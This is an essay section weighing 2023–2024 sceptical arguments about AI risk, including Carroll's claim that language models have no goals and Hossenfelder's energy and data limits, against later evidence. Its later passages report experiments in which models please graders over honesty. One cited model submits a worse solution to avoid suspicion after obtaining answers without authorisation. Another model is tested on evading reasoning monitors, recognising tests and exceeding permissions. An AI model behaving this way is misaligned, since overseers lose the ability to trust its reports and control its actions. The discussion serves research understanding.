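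Klarna, a Swedish payments company, came close to doing what Collier described. In 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 its chief executive said that cutting costs had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting people again on flexible terms similar to gig work.

The wider evidence from 2026 is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than elsewhere since late 2022, but saw no discernible fall in total headcount.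 Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026).

Employment and hiring figures can't show whether companies took people back on worse terms, so that part of Collier's prediction rests on cases like Klarna's. The French pattern looks different from what she described, because a company that quietly stops hiring beginners hasn't dismissed anyone it could later take back.

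Her premise that the tools don't work has held up less well. In July 2023 the data scientist found ChatGPT "practically useless" for writing code, because it got about three-quarters of the way and fixing the rest used up all the time saved. Hossenfelder later argued similarly in a video called "I Didn't Believe that AI is the Future of Coding. I Was Right." In the description, she wrote that AI helps software development less than promised, "at least for now". That qualifier was wise, because programming has become one of the things language models do best, and companies pay for it on a large scale.

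The same viewing list includes a video titled "AI Fails at 96% of Jobs", about a study that compared AI with people on paid work. Such results go out of date quickly, and they don't measure the effect on hiring, which is what workers care about. If AI helps existing staff do more work, a company can hire fewer people even if no program can do a whole job.

### From "not intelligent" to "not dangerous"

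Kaku made his remark about "glorified tape recorders" in an interview with Fareed Zakaria on 13 August 2023, in response to people who say chatbots are humanlike. According to CNN, he thought public anxiety about the new technology was misguided and that chatbots would benefit society and raise productivity.

TechSpot presented the interview as part of the debate over whether AI might destroy humanity. CNN's report doesn't mention extinction. As with Collier, the reassurance about catastrophe seems to come mostly from how others interpreted the remark.

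Kaku was much more excited about quantum computers, which he called the third stage of computing, after gears and transistors. Fortune (2023) reported that he thought the frenzy over ChatGPT could overshadow them. His excitement is an odd reason to be calm about machines in general, because if far more powerful computers are coming, the limits of 2023's chatbots are an even poorer guide to what machines will eventually do.

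Even if Kaku and Collier were right that these systems are not really intelligent, the systems could still be dangerous. Smallpox cannot think, yet it killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. A chess program will beat you whether or not it understands chess. How dangerous a system is depends on what it can do and what people let it control, whether or not it counts as intelligent.

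Some researchers who take extinction seriously have also said that AI wouldn't need great intelligence to cause it. Andrew Critch and David Krueger argue in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that AI could threaten humanity's existence without being AGI or superintelligent, or even reaching human level. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways existing kinds of AI could worsen other threats to humanity. For instance, an unreliable program that helps interpret radar warnings of a nuclear attack could contribute to a catastrophe because its abilities are limited.

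A better version of the inference uses "intelligent" to mean competent in unfamiliar situations. To take control from people who are trying to keep it, a system would have to cope with their attempts to stop it, many of which would be new to it. A system that only recombines patterns from its training would sooner or later meet the equivalent of a glass beaker, and people would regain control. So a system without general competence can't bring about the kind of catastrophe Soares describes, in which AI outmanoeuvres humanity.

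The argument works for one route to catastrophe, but it doesn't cover others or address the nuclear example. It relies on AI systems being brittle, which is reassuring when people are trying to switch a system off but alarming when they have put it in charge of something.

It also holds only as long as systems lack general competence. The data scientist argued that this was likely to last because machine learning rarely surpasses human experts except where there is plenty of unambiguous feedback. A chess program can verify checkmate, and a lender finds out whether the borrower paid. There is no such check for good prose, so by this argument ChatGPT was unlikely to overtake the experts. The rule was a good one, but developers found a way to use it. They trained language models on mathematics problems with known answers and on programs that have to pass tests, and the models improved fastest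 at those tasks.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Huw Price, a philosopher who had founded the Cambridge centre on existential risk with Martin Rees and others, responded in *Big bang, low bar*, where he quotes the editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The House of Lords later took a milder line. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it considered the apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and didn't want them to distract policymakers, but a Lords committee said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

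Collier's video fits the mood of that summer, though neither response to it attributes to her the claim that the warnings are a distraction. That claim can't refute the warnings, but it is worth testing because, if it's true, the warnings have a downside even when they are correct.

The best test so far, Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), measured ordinary people's opinions in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT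 rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. If the distraction claim is right, people who read about extinction should give lower ratings to the immediate harms. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average ratings.

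| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. In the first study, they also made people slightly more worried about immediate harms.

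The fall of 0.42 in the second study is the one result that favours the distraction claim. Its adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, which is too close to dismiss the result. But the third study used the same question with a larger sample and found a small rise. The p-value for that rise implies a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4 on the ten-point scale, which makes a large distracting effect unlikely, at least among Americans.

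An important limitation of the experiments is that participants can rate every harm a nine, whereas legislators have limited time to divide among bills. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a weak substitute for years of news coverage. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted.

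Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public more involved in AI policy, report that campaigns built around extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. This is another reason to doubt that talk of extinction crowds out everything else, since a message that few people act on is unlikely to take up much of the public's attention. It could still occupy ministers and donors, who are a much smaller audience and easier to reach.

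Settling that part of the dispute would require records of what governments and funders did, and some idea of what they would have done otherwise. The lending circular that Collier's press release announced is a small example of such a record. The CFPB issued it six months before ChatGPT came out and withdrew it on 12 May 2025. SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) attributes the withdrawal to a general review of the bureau's guidance and notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. Lenders must still give rejected applicants a reason, because an Act of Congress requires it, but the withdrawal weakened a protection against one of AI's present harms for a stated reason unrelated to extinction.

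## Late 2023: Carroll's argument that language models have no goals

Carroll released "AI Thinks Different", episode 258 of Mindscape, on 27 November 2023, ten days after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By then Altman was back in the job, and people were trading rumours about an OpenAI project called Q* that was supposedly close to AGI. Carroll thought this "hilariously unlikely", but he expected AI to matter a great deal, more than smartphones and less than electricity. He complained that people who knew a lot about computers had thought too little about what intelligence and values are, which had confused the discussion of risk.

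### What he claimed

His first and most important claim was that language models do not model the world. Developers train them to produce text that people find plausible, not to represent tables, planets or hot pans. Carroll said it would be "remarkable" if a network had learned to model the world as the best way to produce plausible text. He argued that good answers are not evidence of a world model, because the training selects for good answers. When he asked ChatGPT to design a course on philosophical naturalism, the first reading on its list was a piece attributed to Alex Rosenberg, a real philosopher, in an Oxford Companion that doesn't exist.

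Hossenfelder had told her viewers the opposite in March, and the experiments with Othello-GPT and place names are evidence against Carroll's claim in its general form. A listener who commented on the episode also found a gap in the reasoning. Evolution selected people for surviving and having children, not for understanding black holes, yet some people understand them. Knowing what a process selects for is therefore not enough to predict everything its products will be able to do.

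Carroll's second claim was that language models have no feelings and therefore no motives or goals. He took his idea of a feeling from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. A living thing has to stay warm enough, fed and intact, and hunger, pain, boredom and anxiety signal that something needs correcting. If Carroll sat silently in front of his class, the students would get annoyed or worried. If he opened ChatGPT and typed nothing, nothing would happen, and he could switch off his computer and continue the conversation a day later as if no time had passed. He accepted that someone could give machines bodies, make them compete and let the losers die, but nobody had built language models that way.

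Carroll also argued that words such as "intelligence" and "values" mislead people when applied to language models. Physicists have the same trouble with "entanglement", which makes people imagine a string connecting two particles. He objected especially to "value alignment", the usual term for making an AI's aims compatible with human ones. In the standard cautionary tale, somebody tells a powerful AI to make as many paperclips as it can, and it turns the world into paperclips. He said that this order does not give the AI a value, because "Values are not instructions you can't help but follow". Human values grow out of what people already care about as living creatures. He did not object to the work itself if its purpose is to stop AI from harming people, but he wanted researchers to call it AI safety.

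Carroll's last point was that sounding human turned out to be surprisingly easy. He suggested that people may be simpler than they think, or may run on autopilot most of the time and only occasionally use their full complexity. When he asked GPT whether it had values, it immediately said no. He agreed, but noted that OpenAI might have trained the model to give that answer, so it isn't evidence for either side.

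### Chess on a doughnut

To test the first claim, Carroll looked for questions that nobody had written about. In his favourite, he asked GPT-4 whether White or Black would generally win at chess on a board whose opposite edges join up, so that a piece leaving at the top comes back at the bottom. Mathematicians call this doughnut-shaped surface a torus.

GPT-4 wrote several paragraphs saying that White might keep some of the advantage of moving first, but that the new geometry would complicate the middle game. Carroll was right to call this "utter nonsense". The kings start on opposite edges of the board, on e1 and e8, so joining the edges puts them next to each other. He said that White, who moves first, just takes the black king with the white one.

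Under the rules of chess, however, his own answer is wrong. One listener pointed out that White starts in check from three pieces. The black queen on d8 and bishop on f8 are now diagonally next to the white king, and the knight on g8 is a knight's move away. No single move can block or capture all three, so the king has to move. White's own pieces fill five of the eight squares around it, and the black queen, bishop and king fill the other three. The white king can't capture the queen or bishop because the black king guards both, and capturing a king is illegal. White is in checkmate before the first move, so Black wins. Another listener argued that the game can't start at all, because Black's king is also in check and no legal position has both kings in check.

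The puzzle did expose a real failure, because each of these answers depends on noticing that the kings are adjacent, and GPT-4 didn't notice. But nobody would conclude from Carroll's slip that he has no model of a chessboard. In the 2024 blog post *My pontificatiest AI podcast ever!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejected the idea that one shocking mistake shows a model's reasoning to be an illusion, telling a commenter that language models are imperfect reasoners and that people make shocking mistakes too.

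Another of Carroll's puzzles was weaker than he thought. He asked whether the product of two integers is more likely to be prime when the integers are larger. GPT-4 replied that a prime was very unlikely and became less likely with larger numbers. Carroll wanted a flat no, because the product of two integers greater than 1 is never prime. But he hadn't excluded the number 1, as he admitted. If you pick two numbers at random from 1 to N, their product is prime only when one of them is 1 and the other is prime. The chance of that is 2π(N)/N², where π(N) is the number of primes up to N. It is 8 per cent when N is 10 and 0.5 per cent when N is 100. GPT-4's first statement was therefore correct if 1 is allowed. But it then wrote that two integers greater than 1 "almost always" have a composite product, although it had just written that they always do.

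His simplest example holds up better. He told ChatGPT that he had baked a pizza in a cast-iron skillet at 500 degrees Fahrenheit the day before, and asked whether he would hurt himself by picking up the skillet with his bare hands. ChatGPT warned him of severe burns, even though the skillet would have cooled by then.

Mistakes like this soon became rarer. A listener had suggested in a comment under the episode that a language model was like the part of AlphaGo that guesses a good move at a glance, and that the next step was to add planning. (AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, had a neural network for estimating who is ahead, though Carroll had told his audience that it goes through a billion combinations without any overall feeling for this.) In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which works through a problem before it answers and which, according to press reports,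 grew out of Q*. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* reported that it solved every text puzzle the newsletter had been using on earlier models. For example, it correctly answered that 20 pairs of dice can't add up to 250, since the maximum is 240.

By October 2026, listeners to Carroll's monthly question-and-answer episode, *AMA* (2026), were asking about an AI proof that solutions of the equations of fluid flow can break down. Three questions for the next month's *AMA* (2026) were about OpenAI's proof in Yang–Mills theory. Models that can produce such proofs can clearly do more than repeat what people have already written.

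Language models may still play chess badly. In *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, the blogger jonathan (2026) rates them as barely at novice level. According to the post's Claude-generated summary, they sometimes make illegal moves because they lose track of the board. This is weak evidence, but it fits Carroll's diagnosis. The doughnut puzzle is no longer much use as a test because his listeners posted solutions underneath the episode.

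### From no goals to no danger

Carroll discussed extinction for only a few minutes, near the end, and relied mainly on his earlier points about goals and values. He didn't explain why a lack of goals should make language models safe, but one delighted listener did, writing that it is "hard to be much of a threat when you don't want anything".

This argument is attractive. People seize power because they want money, safety, status or revenge, and they want those things because of how they evolved. A language model has no such evolutionary history, so it would have no reason to take anything from anyone, however clever it became.

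The standard reply is that a system can pursue a goal without feeling anything. For safety purposes, a system is goal-directed if it chooses actions based on their likely results and finds another way when blocked. A guided missile does this crudely, and training can produce systems that do it much more flexibly. Rewarding a network for completing tasks strengthens whatever helps it complete them, which can include planning, persistence and, if the scoring is careless, cheating. Another of Carroll's listeners compared this to evolution, which gave people goals by rewarding certain outcomes.

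The reply also needs a reason why an AI's goals would bring it into conflict with people. Steve Omohundro, a physicist by training who later appeared on Tyson's StarTalk, gave one in 2008. He argued that a system pursuing almost any goal will find it useful to stay switched on, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources, unless its designers take care to prevent this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called the idea instrumental convergence. A paperclip machine could resist being switched off without fearing death, because it can work out that it can't make paperclips while it is off. Carroll may be right that an order to make paperclips is not a value, but that wouldn't change how the machine behaves.

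The strength of this pressure depends on the job. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no use for a power station, while resources and continued operation are most useful to a system with an open-ended goal and a long time to pursue it. Carroll's description of ChatGPT sitting idle in a browser window was accurate in 2023, but it fits less well now that companies run models as agents that work for hours without anyone typing.

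Carroll's argument doesn't rule out catastrophes in which people misuse AI, because those don't require the machine to have goals. Aaronson told a sceptical reader to forget about autonomous goals and consider whether bad people could destroy the world with a powerful enough AI.

### Models that learn to please the grader

Researchers can now test experimentally whether training gives models aims that nobody intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for one such aim, pleasing the grader. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a model that does what its developers intend looks the same as one that does whatever scores well.

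The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model believed. They generated two versions of thousands of fictional news articles, memos and textbooks. In one, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other, these are reversed. They trained one copy of the model on each version. The documents described what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted, but not how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't simply imitate behaviour they had read about. Putting this information in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might have recognised that as a test.

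Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty. The researchers did this with an early and a late snapshot from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Neither snapshot had received safety training. The table shows how often each broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
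|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot broke the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any of the documents. It became honest when it had reason to believe honesty scored well, even though the same documents said OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite.

A larger set of 14 coding tests used harmless questions of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. There was little or no such trend when the documents left out the grader and set, for instance, users against leadership. The researchers had also tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or leadership. In a set of short programming tasks, it correctly identified which one each model had been trained to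 please.

In one transcript, the user asks for an odd number, but data attached to the request shows that the grader rewards even ones, and the model disregards the user. Højmark and colleagues chose that example because it was striking. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which describes a model that obtained the correct answers without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

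These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models have no goals in any sense that matters. The late snapshot's behaviour depended on what it believed would score well, and it acted on that belief against its developers' wishes. Carroll could correctly reply that this is only a pattern that training has reinforced, but Soares's second claim, that an AI's aims are not reliably the ones its makers intended, requires only such a pattern.

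A model that seeks a high score on its current task has little to gain from planning a coup, although Højmark and colleagues warn that an extreme case might try to seize control of the scoring. Their test also doesn't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding retraining. A model protecting another aim would have no reason to keep pleasing graders once they lost their power over it. And a model that pleases its grader in coding tasks may behave differently in ordinary conversation.

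### A model that can evade its monitors

Developers also look for unintended aims by monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* warns that Astra, a recent model, and others in its class could evade this monitoring. The warning rests largely on tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so it concerns what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra was hiding reasoning in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

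A model can obey an order to hide its reasoning without having a motive, so this result is compatible with Carroll's view. But a model that had learned to do whatever its grader scores highly might hide its reasoning without an order, if hiding it scored well. The newsletter Transformer quoted Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who was "deeply worried" that models' reasoning was becoming harder to monitor. He said that nothing could yet replace monitoring it as a safeguard.

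Other results for Astra are better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. If these results are right, they give Carroll some support, because an unwanted tendency can go from common to undetectable between one model and the next, which one would not expect of a drive like hunger.

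Astra often recognises when someone is testing it. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, which had early access to the model, concluded that this made its tests somewhat useless. A model that had learned to please graders would also behave perfectly in a test it recognised.

Neither the o3 experiments nor the tests of Astra show that either model has a lasting goal, one that it carries from task to task and protects against retraining. The o3 snapshots were doing separate tasks, and the main experiments did not test whether the snapshots would gather resources or resist being switched off. Astra evaded its monitors largely in tests where OpenAI had told it to. Present models could therefore still lack lasting goals, even though "no goals" is a poor description of what reinforcement learning produces.

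### Carroll's view since 2023

Carroll said in the episode that he was willing to change his mind, especially if everyone who disagreed with him gave the same reason. His listeners still raise the subject. In June 2026 one asked him whether boredom is just a useful sign of consciousness or points to something that consciousness requires, a question close to the centre of his argument about feelings. Carroll's website prints the questions from his recent monthly episodes without the answers, so they show what his audience wants to know but not whether he has changed his mind. In World Science Festival's *Exploring the Deep Mysteries of Physics*, Carroll and the physicist Brian Greene also discuss whether an AI could ever be conscious.

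The question that most challenged Carroll's 2023 position came from a listener, Gary Miller, in October 2026. Miller cited Carroll's recent conversation with Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist, about how pressure to predict the world can produce increasingly sophisticated thinking. Miller thought something similar was happening in AI, and asked whether this made intelligent life elsewhere in the universe more likely. In 2023 Carroll saw no reason why training a system to predict text should lead it to model the world. If pressure to predict led animals to develop better models, he needs to explain why it would not do the same for machines.

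## 2024: Hossenfelder on energy and data as limits to an intelligence explosion

Hossenfelder gave her fullest account of where AI is heading in "A Reality Check on Superhuman AI", a 2024 article for the science magazine Nautilus. The article parallels a ten-minute video of hers listed in TwinMind's *Is the Intelligence-Explosion Near?* She was answering Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI researcher in his mid-twenties. OpenAI had recently fired him, and he had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI. His 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, forecast AGI by 2027 and an intelligence explosion soon afterwards. Hossenfelder thought his AGI forecast was roughly right but his forecast of an intelligence explosion was wrong.

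### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner extrapolated from past trends to predict that AI would exceed people at nearly all mental work by 2027. He estimated that the computing power behind the leading models had been growing about 3.2-fold a year, or half an order of magnitude. Better algorithms, which get the same result from less computing, had contributed about as much again. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing avoidable handicaps such as a model's lack of memory or its inability to use a computer. He thought none of these trends was close to running out.

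Aschenbrenner described the intelligence explosion next, in the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*. Companies would use their AGI systems for AI research. A leading lab had a few hundred researchers at the time, and he calculated that its chips would soon be able to run the equivalent of 100 million. If these made ten years of progress on algorithms in one year, at half an order of magnitude per year of progress, the gain would be a factor of 100,000. He compared this to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likened to a preschooler turning into a smart high-school student. He expected superintelligence by the end of the decade, and expected it to then solve robotics, after which robot factories would build more robot factories.

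### What Hossenfelder accepted

Hossenfelder agreed that AI would soon outsmart humans, mostly because she thinks the human brain is slow and "makes constant mistakes". She wrote that a machine that merely sped up human thought and avoided faulty conclusions would already change the world. She also agreed that AI would soon afterwards be able to research itself and improve its own algorithms. She noted that Aschenbrenner makes money from the idea that AGI is coming, but thought his argument was worth considering.

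At least one of Aschenbrenner's short-term forecasts has come true. He expected models to master a benchmark of very hard science questions within a generation or two, and Dubach calculates in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that this took about 18 months.

So Hossenfelder accepts the first of Soares's four claims, that AI becomes more capable than people. She disagreed with Aschenbrenner about the intelligence explosion because she thought he had underestimated how much energy and data it would need and how slowly the physical economy changes. She also cited a series of failed forecasts by AI pioneers. She wrote that a robot revolution would happen eventually but would take "decades at best".

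### Ten gigawatts by 2028

The figures she disputed come from the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster to need about 1 gigawatt of power in 2026, 10 in 2028 and 100 in 2030. A typical power plant delivers about 1 gigawatt, so the 2028 cluster would need ten new plants, as Hossenfelder pointed out. The 2030 cluster would use more than 20 per cent of US electricity production.

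Both targets require growth by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Going from 1 gigawatt to 10 in two years takes an annual factor of √10, and going from 1 to 100 in four years takes the fourth root of 100, which equals √10.

The 2026 forecast of 1 gigawatt was very accurate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest running in November 2026, with 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware. Starting from that figure instead of 1 gigawatt hardly changes the required growth factor, which is 3.1 a year. But the largest planned site that Epoch lists, which Microsoft is building in Wisconsin, should reach only 2,263 megawatts when it is complete in the second quarter of 2028. The table compares the forecast with the largest sites. It also gives the number of chips, which both Aschenbrenner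 and Epoch express as equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip when Aschenbrenner was writing.

| Year | Power, forecast | Power, largest site | Chips, forecast | Chips, largest site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 GW | 1.04 GW | 1 million | 1.1 million |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 2.26 GW (planned) | 10 million | 3.7 million (planned) |
| 2030 | 100 GW | – | 100 million | – |

Growing from 1,037 to 2,263 megawatts in a year and a half is a factor of 1.7 a year. At that pace, the largest site would pass 10 gigawatts in about 2031 and 100 gigawatts in about 2035. Hossenfelder thought anyone who expected a 100-gigawatt cluster within six years had lost touch with the real world, and so far she looks right. But the delay would be about five years, short compared with the decades she expected for robots.

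Epoch's power estimates leave out cooling, which would add about a fifth at Amazon's site, and Epoch expects four in five of the estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It lists a planned site only once construction has started. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the largest sites take less than two years to go from empty land to operation, so a bigger one could still open before the end of 2028. Companies could also link several sites into one cluster. The five largest planned sites add up to 9.1 gigawatts, close to Aschenbrenner's figure for 2028, but they belong to competing companies.

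The shortfall in chips is smaller than the shortfall in power, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024, almost exactly Aschenbrenner's trend. It expects growth to pause until the second half of 2027 and then return to the trend.

Aschenbrenner had already estimated that about 1,200 new gas wells would supply enough fuel for 100 gigawatts, and that 40 rigs drilling three wells a month each would finish them in ten months. He thought the turbines would be harder, but that companies could build the plants in about two years. Dubach reports that the wait for a large gas turbine has since reached six years. Hossenfelder didn't mention turbines, but the wait is a good example of her point that nobody can ramp up one high-end product without also ramping up the production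 of every component.

She was also right that people and permits would matter. Quartz (2026) reported that data centres had added an estimated $9.3 billion to electricity costs in a market stretching from Illinois to North Carolina, and that Virginia had approved a new rate class for very large customers. Her comparison with CERN, which spent years and $20 million just on a plan for its next collider, now looks too pessimistic, because data centres are easier to build and the companies building them are in much more of a hurry.

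The shortage of power hurts Aschenbrenner's AGI forecast less than it seems to, though, because he didn't think AGI needed 100 gigawatts. He wrote that a cluster costing about $100 billion, or less, would probably be enough. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of server power typically costs $44 billion, so the Wisconsin site should cost almost exactly $100 billion. At the same price, the 100-gigawatt cluster he expected to cost $1 trillion would cost $4.4 trillion. If he was right about what AGI requires, Hossenfelder refuted his forecast about the size of data centres but not his forecast about AGI.

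### Learning without new text

Hossenfelder's second limit was data. She argued that however good its algorithms are, "a computer can't learn from what isn't there." Developers had already trained their models on much of the text available online, and the text people add each day is small in comparison and mostly keeps a model up to date. She thought the models lacked people's unwritten, tacit knowledge and information about properties of physical objects that nobody can extract from video.

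One way around the limit is synthetic data, which is text that one model generates to train others. In July 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that when each generation of models learns only from the previous generation's output, the rarer patterns in the original data gradually disappear. Other researchers found that keeping the original data in the training mix largely prevents this. But a model that only copies another model's text still has no obvious way to learn anything that the other model hadn't already learned.

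Reinforcement learning avoids that problem because the new information comes from checking the answers. Aschenbrenner's example was AlphaGo, which first learned from human games and then became superhuman by playing against itself. The rules of Go determine who won each game, so AlphaGo could learn which moves were good even if no human had played them.

Developers have used the same approach for mathematics and programming. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained on problems with checkable answers, without giving it worked solutions to imitate. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Nearly two years later, AI is proving theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades.

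Hossenfelder's premise was therefore correct, but her conclusion was wrong for these subjects, because a model can learn from its own attempts as long as there is a reliable way to check which ones worked. Learning this way takes a lot of computing power, since a model may need thousands of attempts to learn one thing, so solving the data problem makes the energy problem worse.

Her limit still applies where checking is slow or expensive. No program can determine within a second whether a new drug is safe, or how a wet plate feels as it starts to slip. But she expected AGI to make great progress from existing data alone. Because no human can read the whole scientific literature, she suggested AGI could find new uses for failed drugs, or discover that someone in another field had already solved a difficult mathematical problem. If existing data can yield that much, a shortage of new data limits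 progress less than she suggested.

### Robots that build robots

Aschenbrenner proposed using robots to collect the physical data that was in short supply. Hossenfelder asked where the robots would come from. Aschenbrenner imagined self-replicating factories "quickly covering all of the Nevada desert", and she asked who would mine and transport the materials to build them. If robots did that work, they would also have to be built in factories.

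The joke doesn't show that the process can't start, because the existing economy, with its human miners and lorry drivers, can supply the first factories. Her point about the whole economy is stronger when applied to how fast the robots could multiply after that, since the slowest supplier limits the rate. If robots can do everything except make bearings, for example, their numbers can grow only as fast as the supply of bearings allows.

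The number of new industrial robots has grown slowly. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 worldwide in 2024, a little over twice as many as ten years earlier. By comparison, the computing capacity of the largest AI site doubles about every seven months.

The newer humanoid robots still need a lot of human help. In October 2025 the company 1X started taking orders for NEO, a household robot to be delivered from 2026, and said its staff could remotely guide it through chores it hadn't yet learned. Robots that need this kind of help are far from running a factory, but each guided chore gives them an example to learn from, which provides some of the data Hossenfelder said was missing.

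None of this refutes Aschenbrenner yet, because he expected superintelligence to solve robotics, and superintelligence doesn't exist. But people haven't solved robotics without it as of 2026, which supports Hossenfelder's view that the physical economy is hard to speed up.

### An explosion on existing chips

The main objection to her article is that an intelligence explosion might not need any robots, or many new power plants. Aschenbrenner made this point himself. AI researchers work on computers. They read papers, think of ideas, write code to test them and interpret the results. A system that could do all of this could improve its own software without acting on the physical world, and the better software would run on chips that companies already own.

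Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes this loop, in which AI designs better AI software, from slower ones in which AI also designs better chips or builds more of them. Hossenfelder's objections are strong against an explosion that depends on building chips and power stations, because building them requires mines, factories and permits. Her objections don't directly affect a software-only loop.

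In a simple model of the software loop, R is all the research done so far, A is the efficiency of the software, and A is proportional to R^r, so doubling the total research gives r doublings of efficiency. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research accumulates at a rate proportional to A, and therefore to R^r. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, which is an explosion. If r is exactly 1, the doublings come at a steady pace, and if r is less than 1, each takes longer than the one before.

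In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad gives reasons to doubt that the growth would last. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by the end it took 18 times as much research to maintain that pace. He also points out how extreme the explosive models are. In one by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

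However, Thorstad's chip example is less discouraging than it sounds. In those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. That makes r about 5 in the simple model, well above the threshold. An explosion is still possible when ideas get much harder to find, if each one is valuable enough. Software might be very different from chips, and Thorstad is right that nobody should assume fast growth will continue through many orders of magnitude.

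The simple model also leaves out the computing power that AI researchers need to test their ideas by training models. A hundred million automated researchers sharing one company's chips might spend most of their time waiting. Aschenbrenner called this probably the most important bottleneck. If thinking and coding take 70 per cent of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes 30 per cent, AI that did the thinking and coding instantly would make the project only 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as fast.

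He replied that automated researchers would get at least ten times as much from the same chips. They could avoid bugs, which he thought would save a factor of three to ten on most projects. They could test ideas at small scale, as the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did with eight chips and a few days. And they could learn to predict results well enough to skip many experiments. But he also reported the best counterargument he had heard, which came from his friend James Bradbury. If more researchers would speed up progress so much, the tens of thousands of academics who study machine learning should contribute more to the leading models than they do. One plausible explanation is that they don't have enough chips.

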